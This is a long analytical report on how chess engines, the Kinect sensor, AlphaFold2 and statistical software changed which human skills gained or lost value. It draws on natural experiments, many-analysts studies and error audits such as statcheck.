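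Engines then took over the work that humans still did. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions by playing against itself, without human advice on strategy. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same approach, won the engine world championship in 2019. Anicker dates the change to about 2017, by which time human intervention could only make an engine play worse. Vincent Keymer, one of the world's top 20 players, has said people can no longer correct engines.

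During the 2024 championship, a former challenger for the world title recalled that about ten years earlier he would not have been afraid to use an ordinary laptop and his own knowledge against a supercomputer. Now he was not sure that he and a supercomputer together would do better than the supercomputer alone. By these accounts, a person could improve on a strong engine's play for somewhat less than twenty years after Deep Blue.

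This fits the prediction that a skill's gain in value ends when a tool takes over that skill too, as when AI later reduced the value of skill in writing proofs for the Lean proof checker. The study of centaur games does not contradict this, because all the people it compares had engines. It shows who was better at using them, but not whether a person with an engine could beat an engine alone.

The change did not shrink the chess world. Video platforms now have presenters who are not especially strong players and who use engine analysis to explain games. Players also become grandmasters at younger ages, and in 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest ever world champion at 18. Anicker attributes the younger ages partly to engines, which reduce the advantage of long experience and give young players easy access to the best analysis. Both changes are consistent with the prediction that newcomers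 enter a field when a tool takes over the step that kept them out, although online chess and larger prizes probably contributed too.

### Engines as training partners

A tool can also change how people acquire the skills it does not replace. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied this in *Training with AI*, using more than 500,000 tournament games by over 20,000 players between 1970 and 2000. Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until about 1989, which created a natural experiment.

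Gaessler and Piezunka found no systematic difference between the progress of Western and Soviet players before 1977. Between 1977 and 1989 Western players improved relative to Soviet players, and afterwards the gap closed. On average, access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points, which made someone rated 2,000 about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent who had no access. This average gain is small, but it includes everyone in the region, even those who never used a chess computer, so the gain for actual users was probably larger.

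The end of the Soviet Union changed much else for its players, so the catch-up after 1989 is weaker evidence than the earlier gap. More detailed comparisons make chess computers a likelier cause:

- Only players weaker than the best computer available at the time benefited. The effect still appeared when the researchers compared players within the same region and year.
- Players in countries with few chess events gained more. Where the density of events was one standard deviation higher, the benefit was about 25% smaller.
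- People with access to chess computers entered fewer tournaments, which suggests that they had used some tournaments mainly for practice.
- Early machines were better opponents when they had the black pieces, so people usually trained with White. Their play improved more with White than with Black, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Chess computers seem to have replaced scarce human training partners. Weaker players gained most, so the spread in ability grew less among Western players than among Soviet ones.

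Chess computers, however, rarely made the kind of blunders that people make when they are tired or distracted. In games between players from the two regions, a blunder by the opponent raised a player's chance of winning, but the increase was smaller for players with access to chess computers. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that these players had too little practice at exploiting human mistakes, and suggest that a training program might work better if it sometimes blundered on purpose.

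The best players have also learned strategy from later engines. AlphaZero and Leela often advanced the pawns at the edge of the board, which players traditionally considered slow and potentially weakening. Grandmasters adopted the idea almost immediately. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues tested this kind of learning directly. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero and gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters tried these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. Four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and solving selected positions is easier than recognizing the same idea in a tournament game.

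In the learning-by-doing model of Afrouzi and colleagues, automation reduces practice, but chess computers increased it because of how people used them. A player who trained against a machine still had to choose every move and saw the consequences, whereas Kramnik's 2004 preparation let him skip much of that work. By analogy, students might learn more from an AI system that challenges their analysis than from one that does the analysis for them, although the chess results do not test this.

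### Which skills rose and fell

The ratings below combine the game records with players' accounts, which are weaker evidence.

| Class of skill | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Lost where rules allow engines | Chess ratings predicted almost nothing in centaur games, but still predicted results in conventional ones |
| Tool operation | Gained, then lost | Skill with engines predicted centaur results, but by about 2017 people could no longer improve on an engine |
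| Specification | No evidence | A chess position is already an exact input |
| Checking | Lost | Players' accounts that they can no longer correct engines |
| Problem choice | Gained | Players' accounts of choosing which lines to study and when to surprise an opponent |
| New evidence | No evidence | Engines can generate their own games, so chess offers little test of this skill |

The rating for checking covers only whether a move is good. Players still have to judge whether they will understand a line well enough to use it, and nobody has measured whether that skill has become more valuable.

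### Recall and its equivalent in research

Opening preparation most visibly rewards memorizing the tool's output, a skill outside the six classes. Anicker considers it vital for professionals to memorize as many engine-analysed lines as they can. Recall gained value because engines supply far more good analysis than a person can work out, and players may not consult it during a game. Without that ban, players would have little reason to memorize any of it. The ban also needs enforcing, as when the French federation suspended three players for cheating at the 2010 Chess Olympiad by using text messages and coded gestures to pass on an engine's moves.

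Freestyle chess, also known as Fischer Random or Chess960, removes most of this value. It shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 starting arrangements, so players cannot rely on memorized openings. Anicker lists it among the formats that promise more entertainment because players make more mistakes. ChessBase reported in August 2026 that the international federation and the company Freestyle Chess had confirmed how players could qualify for the last three places in both the open and women's fields of a 2027 world championship. Organizers changed the starting position to escape preparation, which suggests that memory matters a lot in ordinary chess but does not measure how much. Comparing the same players' results in both formats could measure this, much as Krakowski and colleagues compared conventional and centaur games.

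Research has no general equivalent of chess's ban on using engines during games. Scientists can consult software, notes and colleagues while they work, and a result counts no less if a computer helped to find it. The closest parallels are doctoral examinations, questions after a talk and job interviews, where people must answer on the spot. These can reward recall and affect careers, but they add little to what a field discovers. Some experiments also require decisions within minutes, and a researcher who knows the likely problems can react faster than one who has to look them up, though a faster tool could remove that advantage.

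Kramnik's other difficulty, relying on an analysis he had not fully worked through, is more likely to arise in research. But a scientist who gets an unexpected objection from a reviewer can usually rerun the analysis with the tool and take a week to reply.

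## Evidence from natural experiments with motion sensors and predicted protein structures

People chose to enter chess tournaments with engines, so it is hard to separate the effect of the engines from the kind of player who entered. A natural experiment reduces this problem because the change comes from outside the group being studied. Economists have studied two research tools that arrived suddenly. Microsoft's Kinect motion sensor went on sale in November 2010, and in July 2021 Google DeepMind published hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by its AI model AlphaFold2.

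### Comparing affected and unaffected groups

The usual method, known as difference-in-differences, compares two groups before and after the change. The tool affected one group but not the other, so the second group's change serves as an estimate of what would have happened to the first group anyway:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the unaffected group)

Furman and Teodoridis applied this method to Kinect in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (2020). Researchers who already worked on motion sensing published an average of 1.18 papers a year before the launch and 1.25 afterwards, while the average for similar researchers in other areas fell from 1.21 to 1.15. The difference between these changes gives an estimated effect of 0.13 papers a year. This is about 11% of the starting level, or 9% after adjusting for career length and for differences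 between individuals and years.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tool. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend in earlier years. If one group is much larger, comparing growth rates makes more sense. Suppose papers on well-known proteins rise from 100 to 110 and papers on obscure ones from 10 to 11. The first group gained nine more papers than the second, but both grew by 10%, so there is no sign of an effect.

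These studies measure papers and topics, not skills. If a researcher's output rises, the tool may have made their skills more valuable or let them work without a skill they lacked. Other evidence is needed to tell which.

### How a game controller automated motion sensing

Kinect was an add-on for the Xbox console that let people control games by moving their bodies. On launch day, a maker of electronics kits offered a prize for software that would connect the sensor to other devices. Héctor Martín, a Spanish undergraduate who did not own an Xbox, won it a week later. Microsoft had threatened to involve the police but soon dropped its objections, and researchers began attaching the $150 sensor to computers and robots, a use that neither they nor Microsoft had planned for.

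Before Kinect, a team tracking a moving body in three dimensions had to write much of its own software. With ordinary cameras, the software had to work out depth from the known sizes of objects and from successive images. Three-dimensional cameras cost $10,000 to $20,000 and had low resolution, so researchers still had to clean the images, trace the movement and fill in missing parts. Most of this code was specific to one laboratory's conditions and of little use elsewhere. Kinect did these steps well enough for a novice to use the results, although it worked poorly in bright sunlight.

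### What changed for specialists and newcomers

Furman and Teodoridis used a large database of papers in computer science and electrical engineering to compare the four years before Kinect's launch with the four years after. They studied 12,549 specialists, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 newcomers, who first published on it afterwards. They matched both groups with researchers who had similar output, numbers of coauthors and ranges of topics. An algorithm sorted the papers into about 50 topics a year based on which words tended to appear together.

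The table shows estimated changes relative to the matched researchers. The last column leaves out the newcomers' motion-sensing papers to show whether their other work changed too.

| Yearly measure | Specialists | Newcomers | Newcomers' other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics covered | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| New topics compared with the year before | +7% | +66% | +22% |
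| New coauthors | +5% | +59% | +30% |

Among specialists, those who had concentrated most on motion sensing broadened their research most. One adapted computer-vision methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. A newcomer who had worked on sound waves combined audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

The newcomers' figures are probably too high, because Furman and Teodoridis identified newcomers by what they did after the launch. Someone who wrote ten papers after 2010 had more chances to include one on motion sensing than someone who wrote two, so the group over-represents people whose output was rising for other reasons. Leaving out their motion-sensing papers does not remove this bias.

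The specialists' figures avoid that problem but may be too high because the main analysis covers only people who published both before and after the launch. It therefore omits any specialist who stopped publishing because Kinect made their code obsolete.

Kinect also cost about a hundredth as much as earlier three-dimensional cameras, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of automation from those of cheaper equipment. Furman and Teodoridis argue that the low price made little difference to established motion-sensing laboratories, but concede that it may have encouraged newcomers to experiment.

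Counting the people who entered the field avoids the bias in the study's definition of newcomers. In 2010, 1,502 authors new to the database published on motion sensing in their first year, about 1% of all new authors. In 2014 there were 2,985, or 2.5%. This fits the prediction that people enter a field when a tool automates the step that kept them out.

Teodoridis also studied how Kinect changed the make-up of research teams, in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018). Teams had less need of motion-sensing specialists and drew in more specialists from other areas. A generalist, a researcher with broad knowledge, often linked the two groups. For example, a specialist in infant seizures may not know what a motion sensor can measure, and an expert in motion sensing may not know which movements matter to a doctor. Someone who knows a little of both can see that the tool would be useful.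 The motion-sensing specialists' own output could still rise, because they had more time for other projects.

### What AlphaFold2 automated

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. By 2020 they had found the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of known proteins this way.

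AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It compares the protein with related ones in many other organisms, because patterns in how they differ show which amino acids are likely to lie close together. It can therefore work well even if nobody has solved a similar structure. In a contest held every two years, entrants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, and judges score the predictions out of 100. Until 2016 the winners' average rarely exceeded 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, which the judges considered as accurate as an experiment.

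In July 2021 DeepMind put about 365,000 predicted structures in a free database, and a year later the database covered nearly every known protein, more than 200 million in all. Most researchers do not need to run the model because they can look up a protein's predicted shape, with confidence scores for each part.

### What experiments still do

About three quarters of recent experimental structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers produce the protein, purify it, grow it into a crystal and fire X-rays through it. The detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not their phases (how the peaks of the waves line up), and researchers need both to calculate the structure. They usually take the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess and refine it until it fits the measurements, a method called molecular replacement.

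Most of the rest come from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM). Researchers freeze many copies of a protein in a thin film of ice, photograph them with an electron microscope and combine hundreds of thousands of images into a three-dimensional map. They then work out where the atoms fit in the map. The method suits large proteins and those that do not form crystals.

AlphaFold2 can supply a first guess at a structure to help interpret X-ray data, or a model to fit into a cryo-EM map. It cannot produce the protein, grow a crystal or take a measurement, and many projects fail before there is any data to interpret. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) cites a large American programme to solve structures in bulk, in which fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins led to a published structure.

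AlphaFold2's predictions also leave out things that experiments can show, including drugs and other molecules bound to a protein, chemical changes to it and its surroundings, according to Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. They compared about 100 predictions with experimental results and found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were clearly in the wrong position, about twice the disagreement between two crystal structures of the same protein.

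Even crystal structures often lack a protein's flexible loops, so researchers at the Austrian institute ISTA now use experimental data to guide AlphaFold's predictions, as described in *Toward experiment-guided AlphaFold*.

### Experimenters kept working and used the predictions

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examined 61,638 experimental structures deposited in the public archive between 2017 and early 2024. The number of new structures did not fall after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021, and papers reporting them appeared in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* about as often as before. More than 60% of the structures from the end of the period used data collected after the release, so the experimenters were not just finishing old projects.

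Researchers changed how they interpreted X-ray data after the release of predicted protein structures. Molecular replacement needs a first guess at the structure, so before the release they used it for just under half of the X-ray structures that had no known similar protein. Afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points. Where a close match already existed, they had used the method more than 90% of the time, and the share rose by only five to seven points.

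Other measures also suggest that the predictions were the cause. A known protein usually counts as a good first guess for a new one if the two share at least 30% of their amino acids. The gap in the use of molecular replacement between proteins with and without such a match fell from about 40 percentage points before the release to less than 10 by early 2024. By then, more than half of the reported first guesses for proteins without a match came from AlphaFold2, compared with about 10% for proteins with one.

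AlphaFold2 therefore replaced some of the slower ways of solving the phase problem and made crystals of unfamiliar proteins easier to use. In *AlphaFold two years on*, DeepMind staff Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) had already listed faster structure determination among the main ways structural biologists use the model.

The time saved appears modest. Structural biologists now spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%, according to a later version of Hill and Stein's paper cited in *What Was AlphaFold?*, a newsletter from the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a group of American academics critical of AI. By the bottleneck arithmetic, a tool that speeds up one step but leaves the laboratory work in place should save only limited time.

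### Did experimenters change which proteins they study?

Hill and Stein found almost no overall shift toward proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, a shift that might be expected if predictions were replacing experiments. The average confidence score of the proteins researchers solved fell by one point, while individual scores typically vary by about ten. But Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026), as Hill and Stein summarize it, compares proteins within narrow classes and finds that researchers moved away from those with scores above 90. The shift was strongest for proteins that few other scientists needed.

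Mohnen and Gans found a different pattern. For each of 530,495 proteins, they calculated how much of the structure AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence, then compared proteins with more and less coverage before and after its release. Full coverage raised the number of new structures per protein by 41%. Additional structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Researchers more often published structures of a protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule, and less often published structures from an unexplored family or with a new type of fold.

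Qian and Mohnen and Gans could both be right if experimenters dropped well-predicted proteins of little wider interest and did more work on the important ones. These opposite shifts would also leave Hill and Stein's average unchanged. But none of these studies establishes that this happened.

The evidence on unfamiliar proteins is also mixed. In *AI and science are colliding*, Innovation Growth Lab (2025) analysed about 5 million publications and other records and found a strong association between using AlphaFold2 and solving novel structures. The group concludes that AlphaFold2 helps researchers explore less-studied proteins. Part of the association probably arises because researchers who already study unfamiliar proteins have the most use for a predicted structure to start from. However, the share of novel proteins among new structures had long been falling and stopped falling after AlphaFold2's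 release, which is harder to explain this way.

Mohnen and Gans avoid comparing users with non-users, but their measure has a weakness. AlphaFold2 tends to predict proteins well if researchers already knew a lot about their relatives, and interest in those proteins might have grown anyway. The study adjusts for differences in earlier knowledge, but it can adjust only for what the researchers measured.

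### Did experts simply continue doing what they knew?

Steady output doesn't prove that experiments kept their value. Hill and Stein suggest that experimenters, many of whom have permanent jobs, may prefer the work they trained for even if predictions have made it less useful. Expensive equipment and long grants would also slow any move to other work.

Several findings count against this as the whole explanation. Experimenters quickly adopted AlphaFold2 for the step where it helped. If Mohnen and Gans are right, experimenters also shifted towards shapes and combinations that the predictions leave out. Leading journals still publish their papers, which suggests that others value the results, though this is weaker evidence because the reviewers are often structural biologists themselves.

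Most structural biologists also say they do not trust the predictions enough to skip experimental validation. In a survey that Hill and Stein conducted for the later version of the paper, quoted by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, 29% said they never trusted predictions that much, 42% said usually not, and only 6% said always or most of the time. People whose careers depend on experiments have a reason to answer this way, but the errors that Terwilliger and colleagues measured give their caution some basis.

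Habit may still explain part of the steady output. A better test would compare established professors with people who entered science after 2021. New doctoral students have no old training to protect, so if fewer of them chose experimental structural biology, that would suggest that the older generation's continued work is masking a decline. The archive counts combine both groups, and less than three years of data after the release would be too little to show a gradual generational change.

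### Effects on biology and drug research

Most biologists use protein structures without solving any themselves. To find out whether predictions helped them, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with those that did not. A prediction added little for the first group, which made up 8% of the 546,646 proteins in the analysis, but it was often the first detailed structure for a protein in the second. Hill and Stein counted the papers about each protein, excluding those that reported its structure.

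Papers on proteins with previously unsolved structures rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on proteins with solved ones, depending on how the researchers counted papers that covered more than one protein. By 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021.

Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies how sperm and egg cells fuse, is one example. The researchers knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold2's prediction for another protein, Tmem81, helped them suggest that three sperm proteins join to bind Bouncer. They tested the idea in further experiments and published it in *Cell*. Without the prediction, they would have had to wait for someone else's breakthrough, Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026).

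The estimate for the whole field has two weaknesses:

- **The rise is only relative.** Hill and Stein's estimates imply that papers in the database fell by about 39% for solved proteins and by 23% to 29% for unsolved ones after 2021. The likely reason is that curators add papers by hand and had not caught up. If they were quicker to add papers on little-known proteins, part of the difference would come from the database and not from AlphaFold2.
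- **Few papers cite AlphaFold2.** By 2024 only about 2% of the papers cited any of its three main references. The rate was about 50% higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones, as one would expect if the model caused the change. But such a small share can explain a rise of 16% or more only if many scientists used the predictions without citing them.

Hill and Stein also compared unsolved proteins just below and above 15 amino acids, the minimum length for which DeepMind made predictions. Research grew much faster on those that received a prediction. However, the sample was very small and the estimate for 2024 ranges from 2 to 200 times, so the comparison supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

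Drug research showed no comparable change. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and an early step is to test which molecules bind to it. The number of published tests on previously unsolved proteins hardly changed relative to tests on other proteins. The estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so it could have missed an increase as large as the one in basic research. Companies also keep many of their tests secret.

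If the lack of change is real, the most likely reason is that a structure alone is not enough to start a drug project. Researchers first need to know what the protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. Research on the links between unsolved proteins and disease has grown since about 2023, so drug research may follow. The later version of the paper, as quoted by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, reports that patents mentioned previously unsolved proteins 5% to 10% more often from 2025. Discovering a link between a gene and a disease has a far larger effect, more than doubling patent applications within four or five years.

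Structure predictions became available for nearly all known proteins at almost no cost, but the work of understanding those proteins grew much more slowly. This fits the expectation that automating one step raises total output by much less than it speeds up that step.

### Which scientists benefited

This report relies on Hill and Stein's summaries of two other studies, which look at scientists and laboratories. Zhengyi Yu (2026) found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2, and that this widened the gap in citations between more-cited and less-cited researchers. Chess computers, by contrast, mainly helped weaker players. The difference may be because anyone with a chess computer could practise, while an experimenter needs a working laboratory to benefit fully from a predicted structure. Yu measured citations, which may reflect reputation and resources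 as much as skill.

Gabriel Cavalli (2024) studied how academic laboratories working on protein prediction responded to the first AlphaFold, which appeared in 2018. Those led by life scientists hired more computer scientists. These laboratories were competing with AlphaFold and needed people who could build or adapt similar tools. Ordinary users can look up a structure in the database without programming, so the finding is weak evidence about whether they need the same skills.

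### How long the experimenters' advantage may last

Experimenters benefited because they could produce structures that AlphaFold2 left out, such as a protein bound to another molecule. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, could weaken that advantage because it also predicts how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and each other. The data in these studies mostly end in 2024, too early to show whether AlphaFold 3 has reduced demand for such experiments.

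Experimenters' work also helps train the models that may replace part of it. Mohnen and Gans point out that a structure from an unexplored family would especially help extend the range of later models, but the laboratory that solves it gets little of that benefit. Laboratories therefore have more reason to study familiar proteins in greater detail. If so, experiments on proteins unlike those already studied may keep their scientific value longest, because few people do them, and may also offer the weakest career rewards.

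### A materials-science paper that MIT disowned

Another study once seemed to provide the clearest evidence on human judgment. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing new materials to its teams in random order. According to Toner-Rodgers, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications. He reported that the output of the best scientists nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little, and attributed the difference to the best scientists' skill at judging which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

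In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data or in the truth of the research. It asked that the paper be removed from the public server hosting it and withdrawn from consideration at an economics journal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had praised the paper, also disowned it. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy rules and its own policy.

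The paper's claim matches what economic theory would predict, which may be one reason people accepted it. Its numbers are still unusable, but its withdrawal is not evidence that judgment is unimportant. The withdrawal does leave a gap in the evidence. The Kinect and AlphaFold2 studies did not measure how well individual scientists judge a tool's output, so they cannot show whether good judges gained more than poor ones. Articles from late 2024 and early 2025 that cite the paper for this claim add no independent support.

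### Ratings for the two fields

| Class of skill | Motion sensing | Structural biology |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Lost: Kinect replaced custom tracking code, and teams needed fewer specialists | Lost: researchers relied less on slower ways of interpreting X-ray data without a similar structure |
| Tool operation | No evidence: even a novice could use the sensor | Gained: laboratories competing with AlphaFold hired computer scientists, though ordinary users need little skill |
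| Specification | No evidence | No evidence |
| Checking | No evidence | No evidence: experimenters say that predictions need checking, but nobody has measured the value of doing it well |
| Problem choice | Gained: generalists who could connect the sensor to other fields became more useful to teams | No evidence: studies track which proteins people chose, not whether good choices paid off more |
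| New evidence | No evidence | Gained: experimental output held steady, and well-predicted proteins probably attracted more experiments |

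## Evidence from repeated analyses and error audits on statistical software

Research on statistics examines human judgment more closely than the studies of Kinect and AlphaFold2 do. Several projects have given many teams the same data and question, so differences between their answers come from the analysts. Another project recalculated published results to look for mistakes. Statistical software has also been in use long enough for researchers to study changes over half a century.

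### From days of arithmetic to one command

Regression estimates how an outcome changes with several other variables at once. To fit one by hand, a person multiplies every variable by itself and by every other variable for each observation, adds up the products and then solves a set of simultaneous equations. With 10 explanatory variables and 200 observations, the first step alone requires 13,200 multiplications, which would take nearly 37 hours on a desk calculator at ten seconds each.

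Packages such as SPSS, first released in 1968, and SAS, which followed in the 1970s, did all of this in response to a short command that named only the outcome and the explanatory variables.

Frank Yates ran the statistics department at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station that, according to the historian Parolini, obtained a computer when such machines were still costly and rare. Yates (1966), in *Computers, the second revolution in statistics*, recalled that his predecessor R. A. Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, had at first dismissed electronic computers as "meccano arithmetic", after the construction toy. Yates (1968), in *Theory and Practice in Statistics*, predicted that computers would soon do almost all large statistical calculations, and that the available programs would largely determine which methods people used. He complained that programmers who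 knew little statistics had written many of the existing programs, and he urged statisticians to write better ones and teach students to use them.

Yates's example of reckless regression was a 1965 study of cotton plants. The experimenter kept the air at one of five temperatures each day and measured photosynthesis every 15 minutes. A computer program fitted an equation with light, dryness of the air, time of day and temperature, plus their squares and combinations, then repeatedly dropped the least significant term. The experiment was mainly meant to test temperature, but the final equation included temperature only multiplied by other variables. Yates would have fitted a separate equation for each temperature and compared them. He did not much blame the experimenter, a plant physiologist who had used a ready-made tool.

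Yates also described mistakes made without a computer. During the Second World War, an economist had to estimate how far European harvests would fall without phosphate fertilizer from North Africa. He plotted each country's wheat yield against its phosphate use, found a neat relationship and predicted a dramatic fall. But the countries also differed in soil, climate and farming standards, and soil holds reserves of phosphate. Yates and his colleagues, who had studied fertilizer responses directly, expected the immediate loss of cereals to be trivial. Statistical software would have drawn the economist's graph faster but would not have exposed the error.

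### The attempt to automate judgment

In the 1980s, some statisticians tried to build that kind of judgment into software. William Gale and Daryl Pregibon of AT&T Bell Laboratories created REX (Regression EXpert), an expert system, which is a program that applies knowledge collected from human specialists. *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* (1986) explains that people without statistical training could not use the existing packages safely because they did not know how real data depart from textbook conditions or what to do about it. An expert system might, for example, warn the user that a few extreme values dominate the result and suggest a remedy.

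Gale and Pregibon (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence Research in Statistics*, mention demonstration systems at Stanford, Bell Laboratories and the University of Edinburgh. Gale's later review, *Statistical applications of artificial intelligence and knowledge engineering*, covers programs that helped people design experiments and choose techniques, but still calls them experimental. Researchers kept using ordinary packages and making these judgments themselves.

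The reasons are less well documented than the designs. One is that REX's creators wrote it to test whether the idea was feasible. A more fundamental reason is probably that much of the necessary knowledge is not in the data. A program can detect an extreme value, but it cannot determine whether the value is a typing error or the most important observation in the study unless someone explains how the data were collected. The regression in the economist's phosphate graph could have passed every standard test.

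Skill with computers also became part of a statistician's job. Elder and Pregibon describe how important influences on statistics slowly shifted from mathematics to computing. Peter Diggle, as president of the Royal Statistical Society, argued that statisticians need to turn their solutions into well-documented software that others can use, test and improve. These views of leading statisticians do not measure how much the skill was worth.

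### Twenty-nine analyses of red cards

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

Twenty teams found a statistically significant link (one that chance alone would rarely produce) between players' skin tone and red cards, and nine did not. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest.

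The full range exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates were very imprecise. The confidence interval for the highest ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The other 27 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.71, a range that still includes both no effect and a substantial one.

### How one variable changes the answer

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position, height or age. To see why the choice matters, suppose referees give 4 red cards per 1,000 games in League A and 8 in League B, regardless of skin tone. Suppose also that dark-skinned players play 80% of their games in League B, and light-skinned players only 20%.

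| | Red cards per 1,000 games | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned players | 7.2 | 20% of 4 plus 80% of 8 |
| Light-skinned players | 4.8 | 80% of 4 plus 20% of 8 |

An analysis that ignores the league finds that dark-skinned players get 50% more red cards, while one that controls for it finds no difference, and the software computes both correctly.

Deciding whether to control for league and club was harder because the records gave each player's league and club when the company collected the data, but counted red cards from his whole career. If a player was sent off twice in Spain and then moved to England, the data would link both cards to the English league. The leader of one team reanalysed the data and found that controlling for league and club might explain why some teams saw no significant effect. The organizers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their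 models without them, then let each team decide which version to keep. Several kept at least one of the variables.

Whether a flawed control is better than none depends partly on how often players change leagues and how much refereeing differs from league to league. Someone who knows soccer may judge this better than someone who knows only statistics.

By the end of the project, 78% of the analysts agreed that dark-skinned players received more red cards but that the reason was unknown. The data could not show whether referees were biased or whether something else differed between the players. An experiment might settle this where better analysis would not, for instance by having referees judge identical fouls by players of different skin tones.

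### Seventy analyses of brain scans

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes a second project, in which seventy teams received brain scans of 108 people who were making decisions about risk. The scans came from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. All but one team had published this kind of research before.

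No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. On three others about 6% did, and on the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. Averaged over all nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

Some of this disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps of brain activity that were roughly the reverse of most other teams' maps. Four of the seven had used models that did not separate the response to possible winnings from the brain's general activity during the task, and the software still ran them.

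The choice of software package may also have mattered, as Yates had predicted. Teams that used FSL were more likely to report significant results than teams that used SPM, although support for this finding was inconsistent in a follow-up check.

The teams' underlying maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. When the organizers pooled the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses, though not always in the region the hypothesis named. A single team's answer was therefore less reliable than the teams' combined evidence.

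The organizers also ran markets in which researchers bet on how many teams would report each result. Both the analysts and a group of outsiders expected too many significant findings. The analysts ranked the nine hypotheses almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96, while the outsiders' correlation of 0.55 was not statistically significant. Working with the data seems to have helped the analysts, but they also knew their own results and tended to bet accordingly.

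### Errors in published p-values

Many published errors are simpler than a badly chosen model. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, wrote a program called statcheck to check these values. It works as follows:

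1. It converts an article to plain text.
2. It finds test results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA), such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05".
3. It recalculates the p-value from the other numbers. In this example it gets 0.055.
4. It compares the two values and allows for rounding. A reported 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from 0.0498 to 0.0613, so statcheck accepts the result.

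The program scanned 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and found 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. Half of the articles with results contained at least one p-value that did not match. One in eight contained a mismatch that changed whether the result was significant.

If 5% of p-values are inconsistent and errors are independent, about half of articles with 14 p-values will contain at least one inconsistent p-value. Finding an inconsistency in half of articles therefore does not mean that half of all results are wrong.

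Critics object that statcheck produces false alarms. Researchers who run many tests often adjust their p-values upwards to avoid chance findings, and *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) points out that the program cannot handle these corrections and so flags correct results. The German Psychological Society (DGP, 2016) warned that people must double-check the flags, because publicly reporting a false error can damage a researcher's reputation. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) adds that the program reads only results in APA format, and cites Schmidt's estimate that it catches only 52% of real errors.

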